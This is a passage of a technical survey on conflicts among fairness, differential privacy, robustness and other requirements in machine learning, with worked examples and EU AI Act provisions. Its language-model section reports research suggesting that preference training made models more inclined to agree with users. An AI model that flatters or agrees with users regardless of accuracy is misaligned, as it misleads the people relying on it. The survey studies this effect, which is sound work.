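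### Does careful tuning remove the harm?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first drew attention to the problem in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). In one of their tests, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and training it with DP-SGD widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis.

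De Oliveira and colleagues replied in 2023 that such studies had set up their DP models badly. Earlier researchers had reused training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that worked well without DP. When de Oliveira and colleagues tuned these settings for the DP model itself, the extra unfairness often disappeared. However, they compared AUC-ROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) rather than accuracy.

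Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5. Four were tables covering income, bar exam results, rearrest and employment, and two were image datasets, one of face photographs and one of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary model, a DP model with the same settings and a DP model tuned separately for performance.

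| Gap between groups in | Datasets where DP widened the gap | Of these, tuning narrowed it in | Of these, tuning removed the harm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| AUC-ROC | 4 of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Selection rate | 2 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rates | 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The datasets differ from row to row. On the income data, DP widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC-ROC, and on the employment data it did the reverse. A study that reports only one measure can therefore miss harm that another measure would show.

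Tuning made the DP models more accurate on all six datasets, but its effect on fairness was unreliable. On the employment data, it improved no measure of fairness. Tuning is still worth doing because the more accurate DP models usually had smaller gaps between groups, and their gaps varied less than those of models with borrowed settings. The study covers small networks and compares only two groups at a time, so it provides little evidence about large language models.

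Tuning can also weaken privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) proved that this leak is modest under certain assumptions if every trial run is differentially private. That guarantee does not apply when the settings are chosen with ordinary training runs.

Demelius and colleagues also tried a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones. In the example above, dividing every gradient by 4 would keep the minority's share at 36%. After tuning, the variant significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets. This is less surprising given that dividing every gradient by 4 has the same effect as raising the clipping limit to 4.

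Another approach is to accept lower overall accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, showed that this can allow good fairness even with strict privacy. This is an improvement only if the worse-off group benefits, because the gap between groups can also close when the model gets worse for everyone else.

Privacy protection can also be unequal across groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, ran membership inference attacks on a model that classifies handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. They measured the attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale where 100 points means always being right. The difference between the most and least exposed groups was 4.9 points with ordinary training and 3.5 with DP-SGD. Groups with larger gradients were more exposed. Clipping reduces the influence of these groups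 most, so DP can both protect them more and make the model less accurate for them.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The impossibility result described earlier comes from *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019). It applies only when δ = 0 and the true positive rates must be exactly equal.

Adding one person to the data can break exact equality between two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose a classifier accepts 80 of 100 qualified people in one group and 40 of 50 in another, so both rates are 80%. If the second group gains one qualified person whom the classifier rejects, its acceptance rate falls to 78.4%.

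Allowing a gap of, say, two points does not solve the problem if the training procedure must never exceed it. Changing enough records could give the same classifier a large gap, and with δ = 0 the procedure must still have some chance of returning that classifier. The procedure must therefore also be allowed to exceed the limit occasionally.

With both relaxations, privacy and useful accuracy are compatible. A procedure can score every candidate classifier on its mistakes and its gap between groups, then draw one at random, with the odds strongly favouring good scores. Every candidate has some chance of being drawn, as DP with δ = 0 requires, but with enough data the chance of drawing a bad one is tiny. Cummings and colleagues proved that a private classifier can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues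 (2018) designed two algorithms that combine DP with a fairness requirement on both kinds of error, wrongly accepting people and wrongly rejecting them. The impossibility theorem therefore rules out only perfect fairness. It does not explain the gaps that Demelius and colleagues measured, because DP-SGD uses a δ above zero and doesn't aim for fairness.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

To measure a gap between groups, a developer must know or estimate who belongs to which group. EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so checking for bias against older applicants is legally simpler than checking for bias against an ethnic minority.

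Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it when the bias was corrected or the permitted storage period ended, whichever came first.

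*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules in July 2026 by inserting a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows a reference to Article 4a replacing one to Article 10(5). Article 4a's opening paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems and the words "strictly necessary".

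The new law also widens the permission to use sensitive data for certain bias checks, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed covering providers and deployers (organizations that use AI systems) of all AI systems and models, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities listed the use of sensitive data among their main concerns about that proposal, Mondaq reports. Many duties for high-risk systems now start only in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick, so the permission is in force before those duties apply.

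DP can protect the published result of a bias check with little loss of accuracy. To report the error rate for a group of 1,000 people at ε = 1, a developer can add random noise to the number of errors. This typically changes the number by about one, and the rate by about 0.1 percentage points. But the developer still has to collect each person's ethnicity first, and still needs legal permission to do so.

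## How can several requirements be balanced in one system?

Adding safeguards one at a time may weaken earlier ones, so developers need to test them together. When no single model is best on every requirement, setting limits on individual requirements can reveal good compromises that a weighted score misses. Knowing the causal relationships involved can reduce some conflicts, but developers rarely know them. Researchers have proposed procedures for making these choices, but there is little evidence so far that they lead to better systems.

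### Side effects of adding safeguards

Adversarial training lowers accuracy far more for some classes than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without it:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
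| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the error under attack was 100% in all four classes. Adversarial training therefore reduced this error least for cats, and it also lowered their accuracy on clean images the most, although the dataset has the same number of images of each class. These classes are kinds of objects, but Xu and colleagues worry that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less in the same way.

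They attribute this to some classes being more varied than others. Suppose a model separates two equally common classes using one measurement. The first class clusters around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the varied one. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 1, errors at this cut-off rise by about 21 points in the compact class and 13 in the varied one. The cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is therefore further from the compact class, at 0.24. On unaltered inputs, it misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the varied one.

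Much of the harm seems avoidable. Xu and colleagues checked each class's errors during training and gave more weight to classes that did much worse than average. This cut the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5% and raised the average only from 15.5% to 16.0%. A later method, described in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), similarly made models more robust on cats and deer but slightly worse on some stronger classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues found such gaps between classes in ordinary models too, though adversarial training tended to widen them.

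Adversarial training can also make a model reveal more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attacks were right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary model and up to 75.7% against an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model resisted alterations to 96% of its training images but only 47% of new images, so an attacker can try to infer whether an image was used in training by altering it slightly and checking whether the model stays confident.

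All six defences that Song and colleagues tested had this effect on a dataset of faces, but the three with a provable guarantee did not have it on a dataset of clothing images. Those three models classified fewer than 90% of their training images correctly, so they had probably memorised little. Using altered versions of only half the CIFAR-10 training images offers a compromise. The model kept more than nine-tenths of its robust accuracy, with just over half of the extra leakage.

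A developer might add DP-SGD to stop the leak, but Cresswell points out that it combines poorly with adversarial training. Adversarial training can create several altered copies of each example, and DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, so using both takes much more time and memory. The copies also make it harder to track the privacy budget. DP-SGD also tends to make models less robust, which counteracts the adversarial training.

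### Side effects in language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on answers that people preferred. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied two variants of preference training to four models with up to seven billion weights, using a general dataset of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

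| Property | Measure | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agrees with | Up 150% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals personal details it has just been asked to protect | Up 12% |
| Ethics | Share of 983 immoral acts the model fails to recognise as immoral | Down 31% |
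| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score among five answers | No clear change |

A greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain two of these results, because it would make a model look both more biased and more ethical. The bias test counts "yes" answers as bad, and the ethics test counts "no" answers as bad. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suspect that preference training made the models more inclined to agree with users, so part of the apparent gain in ethics may not be real.

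The first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate preferred answers, caused most of the changes in bias and truthfulness. The later stage, in which it learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, caused most of the privacy loss. A developer who tested only the finished model would not know which stage to fix. The percentages should not be applied to current models, which are far larger and were trained differently.

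### Weights, limits and chance

Testing combinations of safeguards leaves a developer with several models to choose from. Suppose there are four, and the fairness gap is the difference in selection rates between two groups:

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 12 points |
| B | 87% | 8 points |
| C | 84% | 2 points |
| D | 86% | 9 points |

B is more accurate than D and has a smaller gap, so D drops out. The other three form the Pareto frontier.

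A common way to choose is to give each model a single score:

score = accuracy − w × gap

The weight w is the number of points of accuracy that one point of the gap is worth. B scores higher than A only if w is above 1.25, and higher than C only if w is below 0.5. No weight satisfies both conditions. A scores highest when w is below 0.8 and C when it is above 0.8, so a developer who tried many weights might wrongly conclude that no model exists between them.

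A developer can find it by setting limits. If accuracy must be at least 86% and the gap at most 10 points, A and C fail, B and D pass, and B is better than D on both measures. The drawback is that a model with a gap of 10.1 points fails however accurate it is. If no model passes, the developer has to build a better one or openly relax a limit.

Another option is to toss a coin for each person to choose between models A and C. Average accuracy is then 88%. The gap is 7 points if both models favour the same group, and 5 if they favour different groups, because the two gaps then partly cancel out. Either way, the mixture is more accurate than B and has a smaller gap. Some existing software works like this. For example, one of the fairness methods that *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used in its experiments returns a randomised classifier.

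Whether this is acceptable depends on the decision. A is wrong about 8% of people and C about 16%, so on yes-or-no decisions they disagree about somewhere between 8% and 24% of people, whose outcomes then depend on the coin flip. Two applicants with identical records could get different answers, and a coin flip is a poor explanation for a rejection. A is also right more often when the models disagree, so when the coin picks C for these people, the developer has reason to think they are getting the worse answer.

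A lottery seems easier to defend for allocating scarce places among similar candidates than for diagnosing patients. A developer who uses one should keep each person's draw fixed so that applicants can't keep reapplying until they get the answer they want.

### Using causes to reduce the conflict

Choosing well among existing models does not make any of them better. Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers could often build better ones by using knowledge of causes. Their simulation of hospital readmission, mentioned earlier, generated 6,000 records of patients in three hospitals according to a known causal graph, which is a diagram of what affects what. They then decided which influences a model should use:

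| Influence | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age → laboratory results → readmission | Keep | Reflects real differences in health |
| Hospital → readmission | Keep | Hospitals have different policies |
| Age → type of insurance → readmission | Block | Insurance acts as a stand-in for age |
| Age → readmission directly | Block | Treats patients differently because of their age |
| Hospital → measurement artefacts | Ignore | Artefacts do not affect readmission |

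The full causal method trains a model only on laboratory results and the hospital's identity. The researchers compared it with four alternatives, including an ordinary model, one that added random noise to every input to protect privacy, and one that penalised differences in average predictions between the age groups.

The last alternative used only part of the causal knowledge, namely that insurance is a stand-in for age and that hospitals differ. It added records in which each patient's insurance type came from the other age group and the laboratory results stayed the same. It also trained the model on data from several simulated hospitals so that the model would rely less on the artefacts of any one of them.

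The full causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but the partly causal model did best in a hospital left out of training. The fairness penalty made predictions fairer but reduced accuracy, as described earlier, and made the model rely more on artefacts. Adding noise also reduced accuracy, yet an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the laboratory results, since both depend on age.

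The comparison favours the full causal model. The explainability score was the share of variation in predictions that came from laboratory results and the hospital. The causal model uses only these variables, so it automatically gets a perfect score. Insurance was both the unfair influence and the secret that the attacker wanted, so removing it improved both fairness and privacy. In many real systems, fairness and privacy would depend on different variables.

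The causal model was also the only one that received the hospital's identity directly, which probably helped its accuracy. An ordinary model with the same information, plus age and insurance, should normally predict at least as well in the same hospitals. The simulation therefore cannot show that a model can block unfair influences without losing accuracy.

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the strength of the influences in their synthetic data. They also knew the true causal graph, which developers rarely do. In a real hospital, developers would have to infer the graph from data or expert opinion, and a mistake could block a useful influence or keep an unfair one. The partly causal method may therefore be the more practical of the two.

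Even a correct graph does not show which influences are fair. If older patients had worse laboratory results partly because they received worse care, people could reasonably disagree about whether to use those results.

### A procedure for developers

Without a reliable causal graph, developers have to measure the conflicts and decide what to give up. Cresswell offers practitioners six pieces of advice. Together with the record-keeping that other researchers recommend, they suggest the following procedure:

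1. Before building the model, list the requirements and rank them together with the developers, the users and the people whom the model will affect.
2. Choose a measure and a limit for each requirement, and automate the tests where possible.
3. Before adding a safeguard, look up its known side effects and estimate how likely and how serious they are.
4. After each change, test every requirement, with and without the new safeguard.
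5. If requirements conflict, decide according to the ranking, and record the options, the choice and the reasons.

The choice of measure can change which model developers choose. Suppose the gaps in the four-model table were gaps in accuracy, and the two groups were the same size. Model A would then be correct for 98% of one group and 86% of the other, and model C for 85% and 83%. Model C has a much smaller gap but is less accurate for both groups. Developers should therefore look at each group's results as well as the difference between them.

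They also need enough test data. With 200 people in each group and accuracy near 87%, chance typically moves a measured accuracy gap by about three points. That makes a gap of 8 points hard to tell from one of 9, and a model that tests just inside a limit may actually be outside it.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as safeguards are added. Three safeguards, each on or off, give eight combinations, and five give 32. Looking up known side effects helps to decide which combinations to test first. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions, some of them helpful. For example, making a text classifier robust to changes in words about gender or other protected groups can also make it fairer.

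### Other ways to decide

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) compare five approaches in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*. The simplest is to let one requirement override the others, which they criticise because it leaves no room for compromise. Cresswell's ranking could turn into this if developers used it to skip the measurements. The second is to give up some of one requirement and then compensate for the loss. For example, a bank might collect customers' face images to make logging in more secure, then add extra protection for the images. The third is to diagram how each possible design choice affects each requirement before building anything.

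The fourth approach ranks the options by a weighted average of their scores. It could never select model B, and rescaling the scores first, as Sanderson and colleagues suggest, would not change that.

The fifth comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. The favoured principle must have a stronger justification, a realistic chance of achieving its aim and no morally better alternative. The developer must also override the other principle as little as possible, minimise the harm and treat those affected impartially. These conditions would rule out model D, because B is a better alternative. A team that chose B would also have to explain why it rejected the random mixture of A and C, which scores better. The conditions still leave much to judgement. A team seeking the greatest total benefit and a team seeking the best result for the worst-off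 group could choose different models and both satisfy the conditions.

Sanderson and colleagues combine these ideas into a three-part framework: identifying conflicts early, setting priorities or weights, and documenting the reasons. It resembles Cresswell's advice but emphasizes justification more and repeated testing less.

FAIRPLAI, a system that applies limits in software, trains many models with different privacy budgets and fairness constraints, and shows the people responsible how much each combination reduces accuracy. These people state their requirements in a fixed vocabulary, which the system converts into numbers. For example, a "strict" fairness requirement allows a gap of at most three points. The system then discards models that break the limits, picks the most accurate of the rest and records the decision. In the four-model example, it would choose B.

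FAIRPLAI calls privacy "moderate" when ε is between 1 and 3, but many people would not call the protection at the upper end of that range moderate. When ε is near 3, and ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person's record was in the training data could become up to 95% sure.

### Do these procedures improve results?

Neither Cresswell nor Sanderson and colleagues report a trial of their advice. Sanchez and colleagues tested FAIRPLAI on five public datasets with ε = 1. The chosen models met the fairness and accuracy limits on three datasets. The student performance model had a gap of 6 points, above the limit of 5, and the diabetes model missed both limits.

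These results are hard to rely on because the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. In the test of limits, the model for the income dataset was 82% accurate. In another comparison on the same data, models with both fairness and privacy constraints were only 51% accurate, compared with 80% for models without constraints. Participants also matched technical settings with plain-language explanations, and 91% of their answers were right. This suggests that the explanations are understandable, but it does not show that people who use the system make better decisions.

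Some individual steps have stronger support. Xu and colleagues' method for protecting the weakest class measures the error of every class during training and adjusts training when a class's error exceeds a limit. Song and colleagues' experiments support testing every requirement after each change, since a developer who checked only accuracy and robustness would have missed the extra privacy leakage.
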